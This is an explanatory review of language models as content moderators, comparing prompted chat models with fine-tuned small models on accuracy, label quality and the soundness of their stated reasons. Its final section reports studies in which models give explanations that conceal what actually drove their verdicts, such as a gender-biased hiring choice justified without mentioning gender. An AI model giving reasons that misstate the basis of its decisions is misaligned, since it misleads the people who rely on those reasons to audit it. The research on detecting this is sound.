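# Prompted Chat Models and Fine-Tuned Small Models as Content Moderators: Accuracy, Hallucinated Reasons and Reliability

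## Prompted and fine-tuned moderators, and what counts as a hallucinated reason

Content moderation is the work of finding posts that break a website's rules and deciding whether to remove them, put a warning on them, show them to fewer people, or leave them alone. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in the written rules, or policy, of the social network Bluesky and more than 26,000 in that of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Human moderators cannot check every new post against rules that long, so platforms leave much of the work to software. Some of that software now consists of language models, which generate text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time.

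A platform can moderate content with a language model in two ways. It can describe its policy in a prompt to a general-purpose chat model that has not been trained on the task (a prompted general model), or it can further train a smaller model, with up to about 15 billion parameters, on posts that people have already labelled (a fine-tuned small model). Some models have features of both, because their developers trained them to apply whatever policy the prompt contains. Models of either kind can also give reasons for their verdicts, and a reason can be wrong even when the verdict is right.

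The oldest automatic filters matched posts against lists of forbidden words. Trained classifiers followed, many of them built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) write in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* that these classifiers needed thousands of hand-labelled examples and missed sarcasm and coded insults. In 2023 researchers began giving moderation rules to chat models. In *Watch Your Language* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 moderated comments from Reddit, a site made up of separately run communities, and had to name the broken rule whenever it flagged a comment.

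### What goes in and what comes out

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the task for moderation at Meta. The model receives an instruction, a policy and a piece of content. It outputs written reasoning, a label (violation or no violation), and a probability that the content breaks the policy. The platform chooses a threshold and flags the content if the probability reaches it. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more content that doesn't break the policy.

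The input may include more than the post. Liu and colleagues' example prompt includes the account's biography, follower count and recent posts, and *SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) supplies the comment just before the one under review.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) separates the question of whether a post breaks any rule from the question of which rule it breaks. With a list of *m* rules, there are *m* + 1 possible answers to the second question, including "no rules broken". A model can correctly flag a bad post but name the wrong rule, and a yes-or-no score will count that as a success.

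### Prompting

An invented post on a gardening forum reads, "If the slugs touch my lettuces again tonight, I will wipe out every last one of them." The forum bans posts that threaten or encourage violence against people. The moderator must label the post "violence", "insult", "spam" or "acceptable". The correct label is "acceptable", though the post is worded like a threat.

A zero-shot prompt contains the rules, the post and a request for a label. In a typical example, Zhan and colleagues told the model to act as moderator of a named Reddit community, gave it the comment, the preceding comment and the community's rules, and asked it to answer "True" or "False" to whether the comment was undesirable.

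A few-shot prompt adds some labelled posts. For the gardening forum, these might be "I know where you live and I'm coming over", labelled "violence", and "My wife will kill me if I buy another fern", labelled "acceptable". Zhan and colleagues chose two or four examples at random. Majumdar and colleagues gave ten for each label and compared random examples, the most typical ones, and the ones most similar to the post under review.

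Much of the improvement from giving a model similar labelled examples can be achieved without a language model. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on political texts. On the two datasets where retrieved examples helped substantially, a simple vote among the nearest labelled examples recovered 74 to 93 per cent of the improvement.

A codebook prompt is closer to the manual a research team writes for its human coders. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, give each category a label, a one-sentence definition, notes on what does and does not belong, and examples of both with explanations. Their entry for "riot" excludes a crowd fighting the police, which goes under "violent political demonstration". *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) sets the standard that coders, human or machine, should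 be able to label texts from the codebook with minimal disagreement. The notes on borderline cases matter most for the slug post. In the fullest version of the Bluesky prompt, Majumdar and colleagues exempt hyperbole and dark humour from the "threat" label when the author has no clear intent to threaten. If the prompt has only the one-line definition of a threat, the model has to infer that exemption.

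Any of these prompts can also include an instruction to give reasons before the verdict. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Content Moderation*, required an analysis, then the harmful words from the post, then the classification. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so only reasons that come before the verdict can influence it.

### Fine-tuning

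The oldest fine-tuned design is an encoder with a classification layer. An encoder such as BERT turns the whole post into a list of numbers, and the added layer turns that list into one score per category. Training adjusts the weights so that the category the human labellers chose gets a high score. For the slug post, the output might be 0.31 for "violence" and 0.66 for "acceptable", with no explanation for either score. The policy need not appear as text, because the model learns the rule from the labels. Mazzoni and Failla note that a platform that changes its policy may therefore need new labelled data or a retrained model.

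The alternative is to fine-tune a generative model, the same kind of program as a chat model, to answer with only the label. Zhan and colleagues did this with three models of roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters. They trained a separate version for each of 15 Reddit communities, each on 8,000 comments, half of which moderators had removed. These models still received the community's rules in the prompt, and would answer the slug post with just "False".

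A generative model can also learn to write its reasons before the label, but then the training data must contain reasons, which are slow and expensive for people to write. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write the analyses for a Chinese dataset of 7,200 posts in six categories, and trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on the result. They did not show GPT-4 the human label because they feared it would make up an analysis to fit. When GPT-4's label was wrong, they either dropped the example or told GPT-4 that the answer was incorrect and let it try once more. This filter compares only labels, so an analysis that reached the right label through a faulty step could still enter the training data.

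Both teams trained their generative models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and, for some of the weight matrices, trains two much thinner matrices whose product is added to the original. Zhan and colleagues used rank 16, which means training about 131,000 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million.

### A moderation decision as a deduction

Written out in full, the reasoning behind the right verdict on the slug post has four parts:

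1. The rule: posts may not threaten or encourage violence against people.
2. The facts of the post: the author threatens to kill slugs.
3. The application of the rule to the facts: slugs are not people, so the rule does not cover this threat.
4. The verdict: acceptable.

Real policies are more complex. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, broke public policies from Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 elementary rules and 92 relations between them. One rule may override another, as when a ban on graphic content has an exception for raising awareness, or it may apply only when another condition holds.

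A post may also not contain enough information to judge it. Suppose "the Slugs" is the nickname of the allotment team across the road. The post could then be a joke about Saturday's match or a threat to people, and its text does not show which. Lu and colleagues call such a case underdetermined, and count it as an error if a model treats the evidence as sufficient.

### The errors

A justification is any reasons a model gives for its verdict. A step in a justification is hallucinated if it states something false about the post or the policy, or if it does not follow from the steps before it. Suppose a model is checking a post about slugs against a rule that covers people. "The author threatens a neighbour" would be a false statement about the post, and "the forum bans all talk of killing" would be a false statement about the policy. The model could also describe the post and the rule correctly,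 then conclude that the post breaks the rule, which does not follow.

A model's final verdict can contradict the reasons it gives. In an example from Ma and colleagues, GPT-4 assessed a question about how to respond correctly to coworkers' racist remarks. GPT-4 wrote that the questioner wanted to solve a problem and was not spreading harmful information, but it classified the question as "Discrimination or Insult". GPT-3.5 assessed a parent's question about a bullied child, described protecting children as positive behaviour, and then chose "violence".

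The remaining error is harder to see because every sentence in the justification may be true. A model that has learned that posts about lettuces are nearly always fine might return "acceptable" for the slug post and write that it threatens no person. But it would have returned the same verdict if the post had threatened the neighbours. Such a justification is unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what determined the verdict. Reading it will not expose the problem, so someone has to change the input and check whether the verdict changes.

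Mishra and colleagues ran such an experiment on labels by shuffling a codebook's definitions among its category names, so that the text defining one kind of protest sat under the name of another. A model that worked from the written definitions would have changed its answers to match. On news reports of protests, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B followed the new definitions in about 11 per cent of cases and kept to the original labels in 56 per cent. Fine-tuning increased adherence to the original labels in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 5 to 29 percentage points. These results show that a correct label is poor evidence that the model applied the definition in the prompt. They do not estimate how often justifications are unfaithful in ordinary use, because real policies seldom give a category a definition that conflicts with its name, and the fine-tuned models had only 7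 or 8 billion parameters.

Terms differ between papers. Liu and colleagues call it "instruction hallucination" when a model invents or misreads its instructions, and "factuality hallucination" when its reasoning includes claims that the evidence or the policy does not support. They use "faithfulness" to mean following instructions, not giving a justification that reflects the real cause of the verdict.

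Some steps are only disputable. Majumdar and colleagues examined posts on which Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed under the same policy. For a crude remark about Christ, one model cited the attack on Christian feeling and chose "intolerance", while the other cited the language and chose "rude". Two of the researchers independently judged which model had decided better in such cases, and their agreement was only fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). "Hallucination" is too strong a word for either model's reading.

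Checking the policy settles other steps that look disputable. In one answer in *GMP* (2026), a benchmark in which the rules change from case to case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed a post containing an insult and gave as its reason that the rules permitted insults. That step is sound if the rules for that case do permit insults, and hallucinated otherwise.

### Wrong verdicts and wrong reasons

A model can reach a wrong verdict without hallucinating. A model that outputs only a label gives no reasons that could be hallucinated, but it can still misjudge the post. Zhan and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model had flagged the comment "Very succinctly stated", a reply to someone who had written more than 300 words. A model that does give reasons may describe the post and the policy accurately and still err because it wasn't given enough context.

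A model can also give the right verdict with unsound reasons. Halterman and Keith reproduce an answer by Mistral-7B about a schoolboys' demonstration in Pakistan. The boys met the Rangers, a paramilitary force, at a barricade, "which led to scuffles and firing". The model's label was "violent political demonstration", which fits the codebook. Its explanation then added that the crowd and the Rangers had both initiated the violence, although the story does not specify who started it. This invention did no harm because the codebook counts the event either way and the model had already written the label. It could have decided the case if the rule had depended on who struck first and the reasons had come before the label.

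Errors like this are easy to miss because moderation has no "safety compiler", as Liu and colleagues put it. A compiler rejects faulty code automatically, but a faulty step in a moderation argument goes unnoticed unless a person or another model checks it. If a test compares only final labels, a correct verdict gets full credit even when the model invented the reason for it.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

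Most evaluations do compare only final labels, usually with those of human moderators or annotators. Suppose a model screens 1,000 posts, of which 50 break the rules:

| | Model flags the post | Model leaves it up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post breaks the rules | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Post is acceptable | 60 | 890 | 950 |

Precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rules, is 40 of 100, or 0.40. Recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flags, is 40 of 50, or 0.80. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 / (0.40 + 0.80), or 0.53. It stays low if either precision or recall is low. The false-positive rate, the share of acceptable posts that the model flags, is 60 of 950, or about 6 per cent. Where a test has many categories, researchers compute F1 for each one and average the results, either with equal weight (macro-F1) or in proportion to category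 size (weighted F1).

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 93 per cent here. A model that flagged nothing at all would reach 95.

Precision also depends on how common violations are in the test data. The table assumes 5 per cent, close to an estimate that Zhan and colleagues cite for antisocial comments in 97 popular Reddit communities. In their main comparison, moderators had removed half of the test comments. With that mix, a model with the table's recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of 0.93. Among randomly chosen Bluesky posts, of which Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7 per cent unsafe, its precision would be about 0.26, so roughly three of every four flags would be on acceptable posts.

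These figures all treat the human label as correct, but human moderators overlook things. In a Reddit debating community where users award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind, moderators had left up several comments about deltas that fine-tuned models flagged. Zhan and colleagues found that moderators had removed nearly identical comments in the training data. They also found a rule against misusing deltas, and concluded that the models were right. Those flags still count as false positives in the results.

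## Tests against human labels: which approach flags the right posts

Fine-tuned small models agree with human labels more often than prompted general models do, as long as the test posts come from the same source as the training posts. They lose much or all of that lead when they are applied to another community or policy. Most of the direct comparisons use Reddit, where researchers can use volunteer moderators' past removals as a large set of labels.

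### Tests on Reddit removals

*Watch Your Language*, an early test, covered only prompting. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the description and rules of 95 Reddit communities and asked it to judge 1,000 comments from each, half of which moderators had removed in 2016 and 2017. In the median community, GPT-3.5 had an accuracy of 64 per cent, a precision of 83 per cent and a recall of 40 per cent, so its flags were usually right, but it missed three in five of the comments that moderators had removed.

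Accuracy ranged from 82 per cent in r/movies to 39 per cent in r/askscience, a community for questions to scientists. The second figure is below the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss, but the r/askscience sample cannot have been evenly split. With the reported precision of 87 per cent and recall of 11 per cent, an even split would give an accuracy of about 55 per cent.

Zhan and colleagues used the same archive of removals to compare prompting with fine-tuning. They held back 2,000 comments from each of their 15 communities for testing. The small models were Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Mistral NeMo (12 billion). Against these they set OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from the Canadian company Cohere. The averages over the 15 communities, in per cent, were:

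| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo, fine-tuned | 77.9 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned | 77.2 | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 72.5 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.8 | 76.3 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 65.8 | 77.0 | 43.3 |
| Command R+, prompted | 60.5 | 85.5 | 22.8 |
| Mistral NeMo, prompted without fine-tuning | 61.3 | 81.5 | 27.2 |

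The fine-tuned models lead almost entirely because of higher recall. Mistral NeMo caught 78 per cent of the removed comments, while GPT-4o caught 45 per cent. Mistral NeMo also produced more false positives. The averages imply that it flagged about 22 per cent of the comments that moderators had left up, compared with roughly 14 per cent for GPT-4o and 3 per cent for Command R+.

Command R+ was the only prompted model with a clear lead in precision, although Zhan and colleagues describe precision as the prompted models' strength. Command R+ also missed more than three quarters of the removed comments. GPT-4o was slightly less precise on average than the fine-tuned Mistral NeMo, and more precise in only six of the 15 communities.

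As the last row of the table shows, Mistral NeMo behaved much like Command R+, a model more than eight times its size, before fine-tuning. It flagged few posts but was usually right about those it did. Training on 8,000 past decisions nearly tripled its recall and lowered its precision by about four points. The fine-tuned models' advantage therefore comes from the labelled removals rather than from their small size, since the untuned Llama and Gemma did little better than chance.

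Part of the gap may also reflect how readily each model labels a comment a violation. Half of the comments in the training and test data were violations, but the prompt gave GPT-4o no indication that they would be so common. A routine update also changed GPT-4o's balance between recall and precision. Between the May and August 2024 releases, average recall fell from 56 to 45 per cent while precision rose from 74 to 76 per cent.

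In the five communities where prompting had worked best, adding two or four examples to the prompt did not bring any chat model up to the level of the best fine-tuned model. The examples changed GPT-4o's accuracy by less than two points in every case. GPT-4o-mini got worse in all five communities, and in r/politics two examples cut its accuracy from 74 to 62 per cent. Command R+ gained between two and seven points.

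The researchers then rebuilt the test sets for r/changemyview and r/AskReddit so that removed comments made up 1, 5 or 10 per cent of each. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen acceptable comment (0.5 is chance). Mistral NeMo averaged between 0.78 and 0.79 and GPT-4o between 0.68 and 0.70. These results add little to those from the balanced test, because AUC does not depend on how common violations are. On balanced data from the same two communities, Mistral NeMo's mean accuracy was 78 per cent and GPT-4o's was 68 per cent, almost the same as their AUC scores.

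Zhan and colleagues read through the mistakes from r/changemyview, a debating community where the fine-tuned models averaged 91 per cent accuracy. The fine-tuned models tended to flag harmless short comments, while the prompted models more often missed short comments that moderators had removed. All three fine-tuned models wrongly flagged ten comments containing web links, and for each of the ten at least one prompted model gave the right answer.

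The prompted models, however, flagged removed comments about wars, political controversies and gender fluidity that the fine-tuned models did not. Zhan and colleagues suggest that safety training made the large models more cautious about sensitive subjects, though they did not test this. A platform that used only one kind of model would make errors that the other kind could catch.

### Written rules and unwritten habits

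Each fine-tuned model had learned from 8,000 decisions by the community's own moderators, while a prompted model had only the rules and at most four examples. Moderators also act on habits that the rules mention vaguely or not at all. A model can learn these habits from past removals, but not from rules that omit them.

The gap varied between communities in a way that fits this explanation. The best fine-tuned model was about five points more accurate than GPT-4o in r/movies and r/AskReddit, and more than 20 points more accurate in r/askscience and r/anime. GPT-4o caught only 13 per cent of the removed comments in r/askscience, and Command R+ caught 5 per cent. *Watch Your Language* notes that moderators in expert communities often need outside knowledge to make their decisions. For example, they may need to know physics to recognise that a polite, on-topic answer is wrong.

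The rules in the prompts may also differ from those in force at the time of the removals, which date from May 2016 to February 2017. Zhan and colleagues fetched the rules through Reddit's API, which returns a community's current rules, but they don't say when they did so. Since the models in the comparison came out in 2024, the rules were probably about seven years newer than the removals. *Watch Your Language* has the same problem. It took its comments from a collection covering 100 communities, five of which had disappeared by the time the researchers gathered the rules.

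If a community had rewritten its rules in the meantime, the prompted models were applying rules that the moderators had never used. The fine-tuned models received the same rewritten rules but could learn from their training labels to disregard them.

Outdated rules are unlikely to explain everything, though. In November and December 2023, *Watch Your Language* collected new comments from the same communities and checked after 24 hours which ones moderators had removed, so the rules and removals came from about the same period. Across the 62 communities with enough data, GPT-3.5's average recall was 29 per cent, lower than the 43 per cent it had reached on the old comments. Average AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.60. The new sample was also harder in other ways, since moderators removed only about 2 per cent of comments.

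Missing context caused some of the mistakes. The researchers took 4,131 mistakes from the live test in which the comment was a reply, and re-ran them with the parent comment added to the prompt. This corrected 40 per cent of the false positives but only 6 per cent of the missed violations, or 35 per cent of the mistakes overall. Because they re-ran only the mistakes, they could not tell whether the extra context would also have made some correct verdicts wrong.

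The Reddit comparison therefore measures how much a model gains from a community's record of past decisions. It is weaker evidence about which kind of model is better at applying a stated rule. A study testing that would pair each removal with the rules in force that day and score the models on cases the written rules clearly settle.

### Moderators' past decisions as ground truth

Besides the comments about deltas, moderators overlooked violations in r/worldnews, a news community with three rules for comments. Two researchers examined GPT-3.5's 244 errors there for *Watch Your Language* and sided with the model in 48 per cent of its supposed false positives. One of these comments plainly insulted another user, which the rules forbid, but it had stayed up. The researchers also sided with the model in 16 per cent of the violations it had supposedly missed, because they could find no reason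 for the removal.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Watch Your Language* cites a 2019 trial of Crossmod, a moderation tool for Reddit, in which moderators said they would have removed 95 per cent of the comments that the tool had flagged but nobody had taken down.

Moderators also overrule one another, and a yes-or-no label doesn't show that disagreement. *The Gray Area* (2026) studies Reddit moderation logs in which different moderators took different actions on the same case. Language models' agreement with the moderators on these cases depended on the community and the complexity of the text, and was more consistent for removals than for approvals.

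The record can be worse on large commercial platforms. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets, a sample representing one day on Twitter in September 2022. Five months later, only 20 per cent of the hateful tweets were gone, barely more than the share of other tweets. Users may have deleted some of the missing tweets themselves. Tweets that all three annotators had called hateful were no more likely to disappear than tweets that only one had called hateful. Twitter removed scams and pornography far more readily, so a model trained on its removals would learn a good deal about those and very little about hate.

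Bluesky's labels were more accurate but still incomplete. Majumdar and colleagues re-examined 1,000 posts that the platform had labelled and judged 84 per cent of them unsafe. They also examined the 1,000 unlabelled posts most similar to these and judged 35 per cent unsafe.

Such errors affect the comparison differently depending on whether they follow a pattern. If moderators miss violations at random, a fine-tuned model cannot learn which ones they will miss, and the errors lower the scores of both kinds of model. If moderators consistently let certain insults pass, a fine-tuned model can learn to do the same, and a test that uses the same moderators' labels will count its decisions as correct. A prompted model that applies the written rule will be marked wrong on those posts. This scoring is fair for a community that wants software to imitate its moderators, but it overstates the advantage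 of fine-tuning for a platform that wants its published rules enforced.

### Fine-tuning and prompting models of the same size

The next comparison uses labels from annotators rather than from moderators' actions. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, 2026) covers ten datasets in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Bulgarian. Most of them concern fake news or political slant. Three contain tweets about COVID-19 labelled "harmful" or "not harmful", where harm mainly means medical misinformation and conspiracy theories.

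The researchers fine-tuned encoders with as few as 125 million parameters and generative models with 7 to 12 billion. They prompted only generative models in that range (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral NeMo and Qwen2.5 7B). Their graphics cards could not hold anything larger, and they left out commercial models because of cost and reproducibility. The results therefore show what fine-tuning adds to a small model, but not how a small fine-tuned model compares with a large prompted one.

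The prompts used a short instruction, the same instruction with an expert's definition, a codebook, an instruction to reason step by step before answering, or up to ten labelled examples. The table gives the best weighted F1 scores for harmful tweets. The last row is calculated from the share of harmless tweets in each test set.

| | English | Arabic | Bulgarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
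| Best prompted model | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Answering "not harmful" every time | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

Fine-tuning did better than prompting in all three languages, by nine points in English and three in Arabic. The Bulgarian result means little because only about ten of the 325 test tweets were harmful. A program that never flagged anything would have scored almost as well as the best fine-tuned model and far better than any prompted one.

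An encoder scored best in each language. In English, the best was RoBERTa-large, a 2019 relative of BERT with 354 million parameters. A model of that size was enough to recognise one type of harmful tweet when labelled examples of that type were available.

Fine-tuning's advantage is smaller, and sometimes disappears, when the same model is tested both ways. Across all ten datasets, fine-tuning beat prompting in 28 of 33 comparisons for the generative models. The clearest exceptions were Qwen's results. On the English tweets, it scored 0.83 with labelled examples in the prompt and 0.81 after fine-tuning. On the Arabic tweets, it scored 0.85 with prompting and 0.86 after fine-tuning.

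For harmful tweets, the codebook prompt scored higher than the short instruction in eight of nine combinations of model and language. Its entries listed concrete signs of harm, such as claims that vaccines contain microchips. The instruction to reason first did poorly, with Qwen's English score falling from 0.78 with the short prompt to 0.58. Maggini and colleagues mainly blame a lack of training text in some of the languages, but that cannot fully explain the drop, because Qwen lost more in English than in Arabic or Bulgarian.

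### Newer models and more languages

GPT-4o and Command R+ are now two years old, so a larger or better-trained model might close the gap. Fine-tuning still did better in one direct comparison with a later model. *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025) tested how accurately models judge hate speech in relation to cultural background. GPT-5 reached 71.1 per cent accuracy with a zero-shot prompt, while BERT and four related encoders, all fine-tuned for the task, scored between 75.9 and 76.4 per cent. The labels depended on culture as well as on the text, so the encoders had again been trained on examples of a standard that GPT-5 had to infer.

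Labelled examples can help a prompted model much more than they did on Reddit. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested GPT-3.5 on hate speech in Roman Urdu, which is Urdu written in the Latin alphabet. Adding a small set of representative examples raised accuracy from 72 to 91 per cent and F1 from 0.67 to 0.86. Zhan and colleagues, by contrast, picked their examples at random. A handful of posts may also show what counts as hate speech in Roman Urdu, while four comments can hardly convey the standards of a whole Reddit community.

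Majumdar and colleagues tested much newer models on Bluesky posts, including any images. Two of the researchers labelled each post under the platform's policy, and a third settled disagreements. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, with the full policy in the prompt, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60, the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 had 0.52, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had 0.41. Bluesky's own moderation, which combines a commercial classifier with human moderators, had 0.22. Every post it flagged was unsafe, but it flagged only 12 per cent of the unsafe posts.

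Only 27 of those 1,000 posts were unsafe, so a single post changes recall by almost four points, and the order of the models is uncertain. The set of posts resembling those that Bluesky had labelled contained far more violations, and the four models scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on it. Bluesky scored zero on that set only because the researchers had selected posts that the platform had not labelled.

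When the policy gave only a one-line description of each label, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Detailed rules with exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to a quarter. Replacing the rules with examples of Bluesky's past decisions worked about equally well for the best model, Gemini 3.5, which scored 0.59 with examples and 0.60 with rules. But labelling the whole benchmark with examples cost almost three times as much, because each prompt included more than a hundred posts.

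Prompts worked best with the most typical examples of each label. Using the posts most similar to the one under review worked badly because it led the models to overuse labels such as "rude". Adding more examples to a prompt therefore does not reliably substitute for fine-tuning on thousands of decisions.

Majumdar and colleagues show that current models given a detailed policy can find violations that a working platform misses. They did not fine-tune a model on Bluesky's decisions, so their results don't show whether a small model trained on the same platform would find more.

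Apart from Ma and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuned models with GPT-4 on Chinese posts, the broadest evidence on languages other than English comes from Tonneau and colleagues. They ran GPT-5.1 on tweets in eight languages, using a definition of hate speech and a zero-shot prompt. They also ran, without further training, the most popular trained hate-speech classifiers for each language and Perspective, a commercial classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit.

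Neither approach separated hate from other speech reliably. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hateful tweets only by flagging many more that were not hateful. Perspective was the best of the trained classifiers in all eight languages. Its average precision, a summary of precision over all possible thresholds, was 0.31 in French, 0.28 in Spanish, 0.11 in English, 0.08 in Arabic and 0.02 in Turkish. Only about 0.3 per cent of the tweets were hateful, so a random ranking would score about 0.003, which is below even the Turkish figure.

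Perspective's most common mistake among its top-scoring tweets was treating swearing or aggression as hate when it was not aimed at a protected group. Other errors involved people quoting hateful remarks to discuss them. Both approaches did worst in the non-European languages. A shortage of training data does not fully explain the differences between languages, because English has the most training data but still scored below French, Spanish and Portuguese.

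### New communities, new policies and few labels

A new community has no past removals on which to train a model. Zhan and colleagues simulated this by testing each fine-tuned model on communities other than its own, mainly r/IAmA, r/askscience and r/movies. The best of these models matched or beat GPT-4o in all three. A Mistral NeMo trained on r/politics reached 75 per cent accuracy in r/IAmA, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4o. In r/movies, the best model from another community tied with GPT-4o at 80 per cent, and in r/askscience the best one beat it by 65 per cent to 54 per cent.

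These comparisons overstate how well the borrowed models would do in a new community, because the researchers picked the best ones by their test scores, which a new community would not have. The average borrowed model reached 64 per cent in r/IAmA, 69 in r/movies and 58 in r/askscience, well below GPT-4o in the first two and slightly above it in the third.

The researchers also found no good way to choose which community's model to transfer. They tested whether models transferred better between communities with similar sizes, descriptions or rules. Of 135 statistical tests, four were significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than expected by chance.

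The same thing happens to commercial classifiers and safety models outside the setting they were trained in. In a second experiment, *Watch Your Language* compared prompted models with Perspective on 10,000 comments from Reddit, Twitter and the message board 4chan, each rated for toxicity by five people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 classified about 73 per cent of the comments correctly, and Perspective about 66 per cent. The prompted models needed a definition to work from. When the researchers left it out, GPT-3.5's recall on a smaller sample dropped from 84 to 13 per cent.

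Majumdar and colleagues found a larger deficit for Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter guard model that Meta trained to screen chatbot conversations. On the random Bluesky posts, it had an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. Llama 4 Scout, the general model from which Meta derived it, had 0.44 with the same policy. Scout is much larger, so the gap may not be due to training alone. On a set of harmless posts from news organisations, universities and other verified accounts, Llama Guard flagged 15 per cent with its own categories and 4 per cent with Bluesky's policy, while Scout flagged 2 per cent.

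*CHAIRO* (2026) similarly summarises earlier research as showing that fine-tuned models often fail on rules they weren't trained on, while prompted models give inconsistent verdicts when the rules are ambiguous and the prompt's wording changes. A prompted model's flexibility is therefore most useful to a platform that can write its policy precisely.

It is unclear how many labelled posts a platform needs before fine-tuning is worthwhile. Zhan and colleagues used 8,000 for every community and did not try fewer. Maggini and colleagues had much smaller training sets for some tasks, including one of 645 news articles labelled as extremely partisan or neutral. RoBERTa-large scored 0.87 after training on those articles, compared with 0.81 for the best prompted model, which was Qwen with a codebook. Qwen's score fell to 0.68 when the researchers fine-tuned it on the same articles. A few hundred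 labels were enough for a small encoder but too few for a generative model 20 times its size, at least with the researchers' training settings. These results may not carry over to moderation, because judging political slant is different from judging harm.

A platform can adapt a prompted model to a new policy more easily, because it can edit the prompt the same day. It can edit a fine-tuned model's prompt too, but the model still tends to follow the old rule it learned from its training labels, as Mishra and colleagues found when they shuffled the definitions in a codebook. None of these tests followed a real community through a change in its rules. Zhan and colleagues propose regular further training on new removals, but moderators would first have to apply the new rule long enough to produce the labels. Until then, the fine-tuned model would keep enforcing the old one.

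## Tests of the justifications: where the reasoning breaks and why

In an example from Ma and colleagues, GPT-4 contradicted itself when classifying a person's question about coworkers' racist remarks. The prompt asked for a step-by-step analysis, then any harmful information in the text, then one or more labels from a list: "Discrimination or Insult", "Pornography", "Violence", "Gambling" and "Harmless". In its first step, GPT-4 correctly wrote that the person was concerned about how to respond. In its fourth, it wrote that the sentence did contain discriminatory content, but that the person's purpose was to solve a problem. It then listed the coworkers' remarks as the harmful information and chose "Discrimination or Insult".

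Judged against the four-part deduction (rule, facts, application, verdict), GPT-4 described the facts fairly well. The fourth step of its answer amounts to a correct application, because someone who asks how to answer racism is not insulting anyone, but the verdict does not follow from it. The reasoning breaks where GPT-4 fills in the harmful information. Until then it had been judging what the person was doing, but here it named the worst thing the person had mentioned. The fourth step had already blurred this difference by calling the content discriminatory, although the person did not repeat any of the remarks. The prompt also supplied no rule, only a list of undefined categories, so GPT-4 had to guess whether mentioning discrimination was enough.

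GPT-3.5 made the same mistake with the parent's question about a bullied child. It gave the bullying as the harmful information, whereas GPT-4 entered "nothing" and chose "harmless". In another case, GPT-4 wrote that an ambiguous sentence about feeling comfortable behind a woman "in this position" might involve pornographic content, then chose "Pornography" without ruling out an innocent reading.

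Ma and colleagues do not count how often such breaks occur. They propose splitting each analysis into steps and checking the steps for contradictions, but leave most of that to later work. Their examples fit several explanations: the model may choose a label before it writes the analysis, it may associate certain topics with harm, its safety training may bias it towards flagging, or the policy may leave too much undefined.

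### Reasons written to fit a verdict

If a model chooses a label before it writes its reasons, those reasons may not support the label. A single answer whose reasons contradict its label is not enough to show that this happened. Researchers can test for it by changing the question or the written reasoning, re-sampling the model's answers, or probing its internal activity.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) summarises two 2023 papers that shaped this research. Turpin and colleagues found that models often gave answers driven by social stereotypes, then justified those answers without mentioning the feature that had influenced them. Lanham and colleagues tested whether models' answers depended on their written reasoning. The dependence varied with the task and model size, and it was often weaker in larger models.

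In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example of the first problem. They described two applicants for a nursing job and asked GPT-3.5 which was better qualified. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped only the applicants' genders, it chose the other applicant, now the woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited skills, traits and age, but never gender.

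Their method extends this swap to every important feature of a question. A helper model rewrites the question with a different value for one feature, such as an applicant's age, and the researchers measure how far the distribution of answers shifts. They then measure how often the model's explanations imply that the feature mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two measures, so it is high when explanations cite influential features often and irrelevant ones rarely. On questions about social bias, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all gave explanations that systematically failed this test. A similar test for moderation could change the group that a post insults and check whether the verdict changes while the stated reasons stay the same.

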